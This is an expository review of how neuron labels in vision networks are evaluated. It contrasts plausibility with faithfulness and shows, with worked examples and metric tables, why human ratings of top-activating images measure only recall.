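# Plausibility and Faithfulness in Human Judgments of Neuron Explanations in Vision Models

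## Units, labels and two standards for judging a label

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The network learns the rules for these layers from examples, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of such networks, often attach a short text label such as "dog" to one small part of the network at a time. To check a label, they commonly show people the images that part responds to most strongly and ask whether the label fits. A label can pass this check and still be wrong about how the part responds to other images.

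### Units and their activations

A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number, called its activation, for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for single neurons, channels of a convolutional network, and directions in activation space. A channel is the output of one small filter that slides across the image, and a direction is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

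A single channel might not mean anything. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* by randomly rotating a layer of 256 channels, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones but the layer carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts they could match to units fell by 80%. This is a fair reason to start with the original channels, although some of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

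To study a unit, a researcher runs a fixed collection of images, the probing dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation for each image. The few images with the highest activations are called the top-activating images, or exemplars. Methods for picking them vary slightly. A channel gives a separate value for each region of an image, so researchers must first reduce these values to one number. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averages a neuron's activation over all regions, ranks the images by that average and keeps the top 20. An AI model then receives only those 20 images, with maps of where the neuron fires, and judges whether the neuron responds to one thing or to several.

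A researcher can also synthesise an image that activates the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the technique of that name. A program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah and colleagues point out that the researcher must decide what the examples should illustrate, whether they come from a dataset or from this kind of optimisation. Researchers usually choose high activation, and both methods then show the top of the unit's range.

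### From pictures to a label

People write some labels. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the 15 top-activating images of a unit, with the regions that activated it marked, and described what those regions had in common. Three workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. The researchers used these descriptions to train a program, MILAN, that writes labels for new units from their top-activating images. MILAN's labels are sometimes badly wrong. For example, a person described one unit's images as yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN labeled the unit "noodle dishes".

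Bau and colleagues had earlier used a program that chooses labels from a fixed list. Their probing dataset marks, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The program finds the image regions that produce the strongest 0.5% of a channel's activations and picks the concept whose marked regions overlap with them most. A channel counts as a detector for the concept if the shared area exceeds 4% of the combined area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and given without justification, and that even the best published examples overlap by only 30%. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays the same at other thresholds, which supports comparisons between networks but gives little reason to rely on the label of a single channel.

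Many newer programs use a vision-language model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, which scores how well a piece of text matches an image. Researchers use the score as a cheap substitute for a person who looks at the image and reports whether it shows the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists CLIP-Dissect among these programs. Other programs give the top-activating images, in some form, to a large language model. One of them, MAIA, can also generate new images and edit existing ones before it produces a label.

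These programs often disagree. *LINE* (2026) introduces another labelling program and shows its labels beside those of two older ones, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. In one case, CLIP-Dissect labels a unit "elk" and INVERT labels it "antelope". A person choosing between two such labels needs a standard for judging them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The two standards are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did most to establish this distinction, and although the paper is about language processing, its terms also apply to vision models. An explanation can meet one standard without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst case. In their example,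 a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model, the judge will rely on it with misplaced confidence.

They also make the stronger claim that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and so has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a good argument, but it applies only to people who judge the explanation. Human judgement can still be part of a test of faithfulness if people are asked about the images. For example, a person can report whether a photograph contains a dog, and a researcher can compare that report with the unit's activation without asking anyone to judge the label.

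Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warns about the risks of judging explanations by whether people approve of them. Herman separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. People understand and trust a model better when it fits what they already expect, so past some point, user evaluations will reward explanations for matching users' mistaken ideas about the model. Herman adds that publication makes this worse, because the methods with the best scores get published and later researchers copy them, along with whatever human biases produced the scores. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't measure the risk. A later survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*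 (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), still finds that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but come with no guarantee of faithfulness.

For a single unit, faithfulness can have a narrower sense that is much easier to test. A network's "reasoning process" is hard even to define, but anyone who has the network can measure a unit's activation for any image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng hold that a good explanation describes which inputs cause a high activation and which do not. In this sense, a faithful label predicts which images activate the unit. Faithfulness is then a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, and researchers measure it with scores such as the correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the labelled concept.

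The narrower sense concerns what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat explaining that effect as a separate problem that may need separate methods. A unit could always respond to dogs and still have no effect on the later layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the same point against Network Dissection, arguing that a match between a unit and a concept does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles that concept.

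### From ten pictures to a wrong prediction

In an invented example, a researcher studies one unit in a network that classifies photographs. The researcher runs the probing dataset through the network, sorts the images by the unit's activation and lays out the top ten. All ten show dogs, including a spaniel on a sofa, a terrier on a lead and a greyhound in a kennel. A program proposes the label "dog", and several people look at the ten images and correctly agree that the label describes them.

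The researcher then tests the label on other images. If it is right, a retriever should activate the unit strongly, but the activation is close to zero. A leather handbag should produce little activation, but it scores nearly as high as the spaniel, as does a goat with a bell on a strap. After more tests, the researcher finds that the unit responds to buckled straps. The probing dataset contained many close-up portraits of pet dogs in collars and few good pictures of other buckles, so collars filled the top ten images. The label "dog" was plausible but did not accurately describe what activated the unit.

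Real units can mislead in the same way. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. The label "grass" would fit all of its top-activating images, but a reader relying on that label would wrongly expect the unit to activate on an empty lawn.

Such errors matter because people use labels to search for particular units in a network. Hernandez and colleagues audited 12 models trained on images in which faces had been blurred to protect privacy. They searched MILAN's labels for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then inspected the matches by hand. They counted 142 units selective for faces in these models, against 213 in the corresponding models trained on unblurred images. Inspecting the matches can remove units that the search caught by mistake, but the search never returns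 a face unit labeled "hats". An auditor who missed enough such units would overstate how well blurring had worked.

Wrong labels can also mislead an editor who deletes units to fix a model, because the editor may remove units that do some other job and leave the fault in place. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on images with a random name there. Accuracy was 58.8%. They examined 1,024 units, found 300 whose labels mentioned text, words or letters, and deleted 13 of those, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When they chose from all units instead, the gain was below one point. MILAN's labels were evidently informative in this case.

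### A blind task or biased raters

When people give a high rating to a label that mispredicts a unit's activations, there are two possible explanations for the rating. The invented unit illustrates how they differ.

The people who approved "dog" were right that the word described the ten pictures they were shown. Each picture also contained a collar, but even a rater who noticed the collars could not have told which of the two the unit responded to. The pictures of the retriever and the handbag would have shown which, but the task did not include them. Such a task is blind, meaning that it leaves out the evidence that would show the label is wrong, so more careful raters would do no better. The usual task has this form largely because human answers are expensive to collect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng note that a study confined to the top-activating images needs human answers only for those images,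 whereas most other measures need them for the whole probing dataset.

Suppose instead that the same screen had shown the retriever and the handbag, each with its activation printed underneath, and people had still approved "dog". Then the raters would be at fault. They may have looked mainly for cases that fit, or favored the label because it was short and familiar. Correcting this bias would require a different question, better training, or a procedure that doesn't ask raters to judge the label, whereas a task that hides the error needs different images.

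Research outside the study of labels gives some reason to distrust raters' judgments. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations of a model's individual predictions, reports that participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is correct. The result doesn't show that participants were wrong about the model, because a model can reach a wrong answer in just the way an explanation describes.

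In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found both faults together in a language model, where the inputs are sentences. They collected the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and had two annotators look for a shared pattern. Both annotators found one in 20 of 25 such sets, but the pattern depended on where the sentences came from. For one neuron, the pattern appeared to be the meaning of songs in questions from Quora, but historical events with dates in sentences from Wikipedia. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Annotators could not have found the Wikipedia pattern by studying the Quora sentences more carefully, so this part of the illusion comes from hidden evidence.

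The annotators also saw sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%), and only one did in another 11. Bolukbasi and colleagues list annotator error among the sources of the illusion, but they also allow that sentences from one collection may share a topic by chance, in which case the annotators saw a real pattern. Either way, 14% is far below 80%, so the annotators' readiness to see patterns explains only a small part of that study's result. The narrow range of sentences they saw explains more.

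## Studies in which people rate labels against top-activating images

The best-known studies that test labels against top-activating images differ mainly in who writes the labels and how people are allowed to answer. The researchers also drew quite different conclusions from the scores.

### Workers who write the label themselves

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied what a network learns when trained only to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. They compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to distinguish 205 kinds of place and the other 1,000 kinds of object. For each unit, workers on Mechanical Turk saw 60 top-activating images, cut down to the regions that activated it. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements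 and colours to whole scenes. The set also included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers had to mark all three as misfits before they could submit an answer.

Zhou and colleagues scored a unit by the share of images that fitted the worker's theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Among these, units for colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes in the later ones. The scene network had more object units than the object network, although it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues concluded that object detectors emerge when a network learns to classify scenes.

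The workers' marks only weakly support this, because each worker chose the theme and then marked the images that didn't fit it. A worker who writes "vehicles" instead of "car" can keep the lorries, which gives the unit a higher score. The three planted images would identify workers who clicked without looking, but they probably did little to test whether borderline images fit the theme.

Zhou and colleagues had better evidence from a second test. They took 8,220 images in which people had already marked the objects, and measured how well the regions that activated a unit overlapped with the objects its label named. The images were not chosen for how strongly they activated the unit, and the overlap was still very good for many units.

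Zhou and colleagues call the workers' score "precision". Researchers who treat a label as a prediction about the unit would call it recall, which is the share of images activating the unit that show the labelled concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng have since proved that ratings of top-activating images measure only recall.

For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues also had workers write labels, but measured whether three workers who saw the same 15 images wrote similar ones. They asked for one sentence to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" and warned workers that the regions might show several different things. Workers first had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for each of two units. They spent about 30 seconds on each answer and earned eight cents for it.

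The researchers compared the sentences with BERTScore, which uses a language model to rate how close two sentences are in meaning and gives identical sentences a score of 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks. A low score can come from wording alone. For one unit, the three descriptions were "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs", which differ very little. For another, they were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and only "long, thin objects" would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a pencil.

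Hernandez and colleagues then used the workers' sentences to judge MILAN, the program they had trained on them. On four networks held out from training, MILAN's labels scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. They presented this comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN was reliable.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, gave every unit in the collection of human descriptions the same label, "depictions", and it scored better than the labels from any program. They suspect that the human descriptions are so noisy and inconsistent that a generic word matches them better than a specific one does. They conclude that the collection can't serve as ground truth for comparing programs.

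### Workers who judge someone else's label

Other researchers supply the label and ask people only whether it fits. Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection this way, on a network trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of the patches. To compare the program's labels with human-written ones, Bau and colleagues took human labels from Zhou and colleagues' work and kept only the units for which raters agreed with the human label. A second group of raters then judged the human labels again, which gave a ceiling for the program's labels.

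| Layer | Units kept | Human labels approved the second time | Network Dissection labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues concluded that in the last of these layers the program's labels were comparable to human ones. They attributed its poor result in the first layer to the limited colours and textures on its list of concepts. The comparison leaves out 494 of the 1,376 units, more than a third, because their human labels failed the first rating. The table also gives a rough idea of how repeatable a rating is. Every human label in it had already passed once, yet between 9% and 24% failed with new raters.

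A more serious problem is that the human labels were also based on top-activating images. For one unit, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the program produced "crosswalk". Both labels would fit patches of painted road, so a rater who sees only road can't tell which is right. An image of window blinds would help, because the unit should respond to it only if "horizontal lines" is right.

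Oikarinen and Weng (2022) ran two studies of their labelling program, CLIP-Dissect. In the smaller one, two evaluators each judged 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in two networks. For each unit, they saw ten top-activating images and answered whether the description would "match this set of images". A yes counted as 1, a maybe as 0.5 and a no as 0. The average was 0.655, which Oikarinen and Weng report as a good match for 65.5% of the units. That reading is generous, since many of the points could have come from "maybe" answers. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units and opposite answers for 2.4%.

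The larger study used Mechanical Turk and covered 200 random units in each of the same layers, or all units in layers with fewer than 200. Three raters per unit saw the ten top-activating images and rated the label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The mean rating was 3.57, and layer averages ranged from 3.33 to 3.90, with the highest in the earliest layers. Oikarinen and Weng took this to show that users on average agree with the program's labels.

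As a check, they replaced the labels of ten units per layer with random words from the program's list of 20,000 common English words. The random words still received an average rating of 2.61, so the average for the program's own labels was only about 40% of the way from that rating to unanimous strong agreement.

Oikarinen and Weng attribute the high score for random words to noise in the ratings, but random clicking can't fully explain it. Random clicks would average 3, so if careful raters gave every random word a 1, about 80% of all answers would have to be random clicks to bring the average up to 2.61. With that many random clicks, the program's labels could have averaged at most 3.4, even if every careful rater had given them a 5, but they averaged 3.57. Either some raters looked at the pictures and were lenient, or some of the random words happened to fit.

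Bai and colleagues compared labels from Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and their own program, Describe-and-Dissect. They tested 800 units from one network and 200 from another, and three workers judged each unit. Each worker saw ten top-activating images and the four labels for a unit. For each label, the worker answered "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" on a five-point scale, and then picked the best label.

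In the first network, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 3.67, MILAN at 3.21 and Network Dissection at 3.14. Workers picked its label as the best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time. Results for the second network were similar. Bai and colleagues concluded that Describe-and-Dissect gives better descriptions than the others and is more than twice as likely to be chosen as the best.

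Describe-and-Dissect's labelling method gave it an advantage in this comparison. It finds a unit's top-activating images, has one model caption each of them, and has a language model summarise what most of the captions share. The workers then compared that summary with top-activating images chosen by the same program. Bai and colleagues ranked images by a unit's average activation over the whole picture, but they think ranking by its peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

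Their program also tests its candidate labels on the unit. It generates ten new images for each of five candidates and runs them through the network. It ranks a candidate higher if its images activate the unit strongly and resemble the original top-activating ones. This step could in principle catch a label that describes the original images well but the unit badly. In a separate test on 200 units, adding the step raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97. That small gain is weak evidence of whether the step works, because raters who see only the original images cannot tell whether a label has become more faithful.

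Bai and colleagues threw out about 27% of the responses because the label a worker picked as the best was not among those the worker had rated highest. This filter removes only some careless answers, since a worker who clicked at random would still pass it 36% of the time.

### How one unit can show several clear patterns

None of these studies showed raters a unit's top images from two datasets side by side. In a language model, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the pattern in a neuron's top-activating sentences can change completely with the dataset, and they attribute this to how the model arranges sentences in its embedding space.

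The language model BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A neuron in the last layer is one axis of this space. More generally, if *x* is the point for a sentence and *v* is any direction, the activation is the dot product ⟨*x*, *v*⟩, which measures how far the point lies along that direction. The top-activating sentences in a collection *S* are those with the highest activations, so they depend on *S* as well as on *v*.

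The illusion then arises because points close together in the space tend to have similar meanings, and each collection of text fills its own region. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from the 768 numbers which of four collections a sentence came from, and it did so with high accuracy.

If a researcher sorts Quora questions by one neuron's activation, the top ten lie at one edge of the region that Quora questions occupy. Neighbouring sentences there tend to share a topic, so an annotator sees a clear pattern. The top ten Wikipedia sentences lie at the edge of a different region, where neighbouring sentences share a different topic. The neuron whose top sentences were about the meanings of songs on Quora and dated historical events on Wikipedia showed a third pattern in a collection of novels, where characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out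 of bags and pockets. Each pattern was present in the sentences, but none describes what activates the neuron in general.

If this account is right, any direction should produce patterns, not just those of individual neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested 33 random directions, and both annotators found a pattern in 27 of them (82%), compared with 80% of real neurons. The patterns covered about seven of the ten sentences in both cases. So a clear theme among the top examples is not evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything.

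Some neurons may still have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only within the region of one dataset. As a rough test, they checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, and for 7.4% in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

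It is unclear how far this applies to images. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of a vision network, most of the matches between its channels and concepts disappeared, so single channels in that network differed from random directions. This makes it less likely that every pattern in a vision unit's top images is an accident of which images the collection contains.

People who judge a vision unit's label by its top-activating images can also reject a correct label. Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for one class, so its correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng ran the CIFAR-100 images, which include no birds, through a network with separate units for different kinds of heron. Pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs activated two of these units most strongly, but their program still found the right names. A person asked whether "heron" fitted those pictures would have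 had to say no.

### What agreement between raters can show

A high rating in these studies means that the label describes the images shown. If several raters agree, the match probably doesn't depend on one person's unusual interpretation. These ratings are useful because a label that most people reject even for the top-activating images is usually flawed, unless the image collection has no examples of the concept, as with the herons.

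The rating doesn't show whether the label also fits images that activate the unit less strongly. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the units their program could label best. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well. At 1% and 5%, many images showed things only slightly related to the label, although labels for colours fitted better.

This could happen even with a faithful label. If a collection of 50,000 images contains 50 buses, only the top 0.1% of images ranked by a perfect bus detector will show buses. It then matters whether the unit still responds strongly to the images that follow, but people who judge only how well a label fits the pictures can't tell.

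Agreement between raters doesn't rule out error from the choice of images, because all the raters see the same ones. Averaging over more raters reduces the errors that each makes independently but leaves this shared error the same size. In the invented example of the unit that responds to buckled straps, three hundred raters would be as likely to approve the label "dog" as three would.

Oikarinen and Weng's program labelled a unit in the first layer of a network "underwater", but they think it probably responds to blue. The people who had described that unit for Hernandez and colleagues had made the same mistake, so it would have been misleading to count their description as independent confirmation of the label.

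High agreement can even result from using a narrow image collection, because the top images are then more alike and people settle more easily on the same description. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether a set had a pattern for only 8% of the sets from neurons, compared with 38% of the random sets. They agreed most often about patterns that tended to change with the collection.

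Top-activating images represent a unit better when it responds to only one thing. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a layer's activity through units with more specific meanings. Labelling programs that rely on language models might do better on such units, because the top images show more of what each unit responds to. For an ordinary channel that responds to several unrelated things, the top ten images may show just one of them.

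Raters contradicted themselves in over a quarter of Bai and colleagues' responses, and they gave random words nearly neutral scores. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, crowd workers often make errors and might favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge. Such a bias could lead them to rate a familiar word above a correct technical one.

Careless errors mostly pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, making good labels look worse and bad ones look better. They can't explain why a wrong label would get consistently high ratings, but the selection of images can. It is hard to tell from these studies how much the raters' own bias adds. Apart from Zhou and colleagues' three planted images, raters saw almost no images that the unit had failed to respond to, so they had little chance to ignore such evidence.

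## What a perfect score on top-activating images proves

A label can be wrong about a unit even when careful raters give the label a perfect score on the unit's top-activating images. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues worked out which errors such a score can miss and which other scores would detect them.

### Scoring a label by comparing two lists

Their framework, NeuronEval, starts from two lists of numbers, each with one entry per image in the probing dataset. The activation vector, *a*, holds the unit's activations. The concept vector, *c*, records how well the label fits each image. When people judge the images, each entry in *c* is the share of raters who say the concept is present. The entries can also come from an annotated dataset or a vision-language model. A score is any formula that turns *a* and *c* into one number, where a higher number is supposed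 to mean a better label.

Almost all the evaluations that Oikarinen and colleagues collected from 19 studies fit this description. Some of those studies paid people to look at pictures, some used annotated pixels, and some had a language model predict activations. In the framework, the evaluations differ in the formula, the source of the concept vector, the set of inputs, and whether an entry stands for a whole input or a small part of it. Because the framework separates these choices, we can assume a perfect concept vector and examine the formula alone.

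Many formulas need yes-or-no entries. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore count a fixed share of the images, those with the highest activations, as active and the rest as inactive. They also round each entry of the concept vector to 0 or 1. Every image then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Label true of the image | Label false of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
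| Unit inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

These names are based on treating the label as a prediction, so a false positive, for example, is an image that shows the concept but doesn't activate the unit.

### Why the usual rating task measures recall

In the usual task, the researcher selects images that activate the unit strongly. These are the images in the top row of the table, and there are TP + FN of them. Raters then say which of them show the concept, and the number that do is TP. The score is the share of images that pass:

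recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The bottom row doesn't appear in this formula, so no fact about inactive images can change the score.

Some researchers ask one question about the whole set of pictures, such as whether the label matches it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat this as a less precise way of asking about each image, and they classify the result as approximately recall. That seems right for most purposes, although a rater with a five-point scale can also mark a label down for being too broad, which recall can't do. Shown ten spaniels and the label "animal", the rater might give it a 3 because "spaniel" would be better, even though "animal" is true of every picture. But the rater is comparing the label only with those ten pictures. If the unit also responds to terriers, "spaniel" is wrong too, and the rater can't tell that from the pictures.

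Other scores use at least part of the bottom row:

| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of images showing the concept that activate the unit |
| IoU (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | Images with both the concept and a response, as a share of those with either |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | Share of images for which the label predicts correctly |

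IoU is the overlap measure that Bau and colleagues used on image regions. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

The correlation score uses the activations themselves, without dividing them into active and inactive. For *n* images it is

correlation = (1/*n*) × Σ (*aᵢ* − mean of *a*)(*cᵢ* − mean of *c*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *c*)

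Each image adds to the sum if its activation and its concept entry are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it if they disagree. When all the entries are 0 or 1, this reduces to

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a unit that responds only to pets. The probing dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. They compare four labels by recall, precision and IoU. The correlations in the last column come from the formula above.

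| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" ties with the correct label, "pet", on recall, because all three active images show animals. "Dog" and "cat" tie with "pet" on precision, because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. The correlation for "animal" is undefined, because the label is true of all six images and its standard deviation is therefore zero. This also means that "animal" can't be used to predict which of the six images will activate the unit.

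### A label that is too generic

The same error is harder to notice in a collection of realistic size. Suppose 50,000 photographs include 50 of flying birds and 50 of perched birds. A unit is active only on the flying birds, and a program labels it "bird". Raters who see the top ten images will approve the label, and they would still approve it if they saw all 50 images that activate the unit. Recall is 1 because all 50 show birds. But precision is 0.5, because a person who relied on the label would expect the unit to respond to all 100 bird images, and it responds to only half of them.

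Accuracy doesn't help here, because the label "bird" correctly predicts no response for the 49,900 photographs without birds and so scores (50 + 49,900) / 50,000 = 0.999. The correlation drops much further, from 1 for "bird in flight" to about 0.71 for "bird". The IoU for "bird" is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

A unit may respond to a concept only in a certain context, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' example of a unit that responds to birds only when they are flying. Hernandez and colleagues' unit for grass near animals has the same problem if it is labeled "grass". The top images may also all share a concept through a spurious correlation. The concept then has little to do with the unit's response, and other images that show it don't activate the unit.

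### A label that is too specific

Top-activating images can also hide the opposite error. Suppose another unit is active on 500 pictures of cats but responds slightly more strongly to black ones. All of its top ten images are black cats, and a program labels it "black cat". Every image the raters see fits the label. But only 100 of the 500 cats are black, so the label's recall over all the images that activate the unit is 0.2. In a collection of 50,000 images, the correlation would be about 0.45. The correct label, "cat", would get the same perfect score on the top ten, so raters couldn't tell from those images that it is the better label.

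This case goes further than the paper's argument. Oikarinen and colleagues also use "black cat" as an example of an overly specific label, but they count recall among the scores that expose such labels. Recall does expose them if raters see all the images that activate the unit, or a random selection, but it can miss them if raters see only the top ten. The paper's main test deletes concept labels at random, so about half of the top ten would lose theirs and recall would drop. In the cat example, the label is false only of images lower in the ranking, which raters don't see.

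This error seems to occur in practice. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that two labelling programs, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, focus on highly activating images and produce overly specific labels.

Showing more images doesn't automatically solve this, because someone has to decide how many of them count as active. A generous cutoff makes even the correct label for the perfect bus detector score poorly, while counting only the top ten images as active might give "red bus" a recall of 1.

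The invented unit that responds to buckled straps shows that one label can have both faults. "Dog" is too generic because it covers dogs without collars, and too specific because it leaves out handbags. It still fits all of the top ten images, so it gets a perfect score. That score shows only that the label is true of those ten images. "Animal" would get the same score, and so would "photograph", which is true of every image in the collection and therefore has a recall of 1 for any unit.

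### Removing and adding concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores reveal these errors by damaging the concept vector of a unit's correct label and checking whether each score fell.

The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the vector to 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for all cats. The Extra Labels Test changes enough random 0s to 1s to roughly double the number of 1s, which imitates a label that is too generic. The result of each test is the percentage of units for which the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001. A score passes if this percentage exceeds 90%.

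The researchers ran both tests on real units in eight settings, covering image classifiers, networks trained to recognise bird attributes, and two language models. Some of the units were outputs trained to represent a known concept. For hidden units, whose function nobody knows for certain, they treated the class label with the highest IoU as correct. They also simulated ideal units, whose activations match a concept exactly, for concepts present in anywhere from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

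The comparison covered 18 scores, including cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the means. AUC, another of the scores, is the chance that the label applies more strongly to a random active image than to a random inactive one, with ties counted as half. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall, which a researcher draws by gradually lowering the threshold for saying that the concept is present. The mean activation difference is the average activation on images that show the concept minus the average on those that don't.

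| Score | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
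| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

These are averages over the real units. Only the last five scores in the table pass, and none of the seven others that Oikarinen and colleagues tested clearly passes.

Recall always scores 0% on the Extra Labels Test because extra labels can't lower it. A label added to an inactive image doesn't change recall, and one added to an active image raises it. This is true however many images or raters a study has.

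Precision has the opposite weakness, because it favours labels that are too specific. Deleting half of the labels at random removes about the same share of true and false positives, so their ratio hardly changes. It rises slightly for some units and falls slightly for others, which explains why the measured result is close to one half. Some tests on generated images also favour labels that are too specific. For example, the CoSy benchmark, as *LINE* describes it, uses the mean activation difference and a form of AUC that Oikarinen and colleagues found to fail the Missing Labels Test.

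### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Apart from recall and precision, most of the failing scores work reasonably well for common concepts. They become unreliable when nearly all images neither show the concept nor activate the unit, because the few images on which the label is wrong then barely affect the score, as happened with the accuracy of "bird".

Suppose a unit is ideal and a share γ of images show the concept. Doubling the number of labels adds false positives equal to a share γ of all images, so accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − γ. Accuracy therefore falls to 0.9 if the concept appears in 10% of images, but only to 0.999 if it appears in 0.1%, as each class does in ImageNet. IoU falls by one half and F1 by one third in both cases, because neither formula includes true negatives.

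The real units follow the same pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues used only bird attributes that appear in at least 5% of the images. For the units of one network trained on these attributes, adding labels always lowered AUC. For the output units of an ImageNet classifier, it lowered AUC only 30% of the time. Adding labels never lowered recall in either setting.

The threshold of 0.001 for counting a fall is arbitrary, and it affects some of the percentages. When γ is 0.001, for instance, accuracy falls by almost exactly the threshold amount. A smaller threshold would let accuracy pass at that frequency, but accuracy would fail again for a rare enough concept. F1 would pass for an ideal unit at any threshold below one third, however rare the concept.

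Rarity matters because nobody knows in advance how often a unit activates. It matters even more for sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages each unit to activate on very few inputs.

### Why adding random images is not enough

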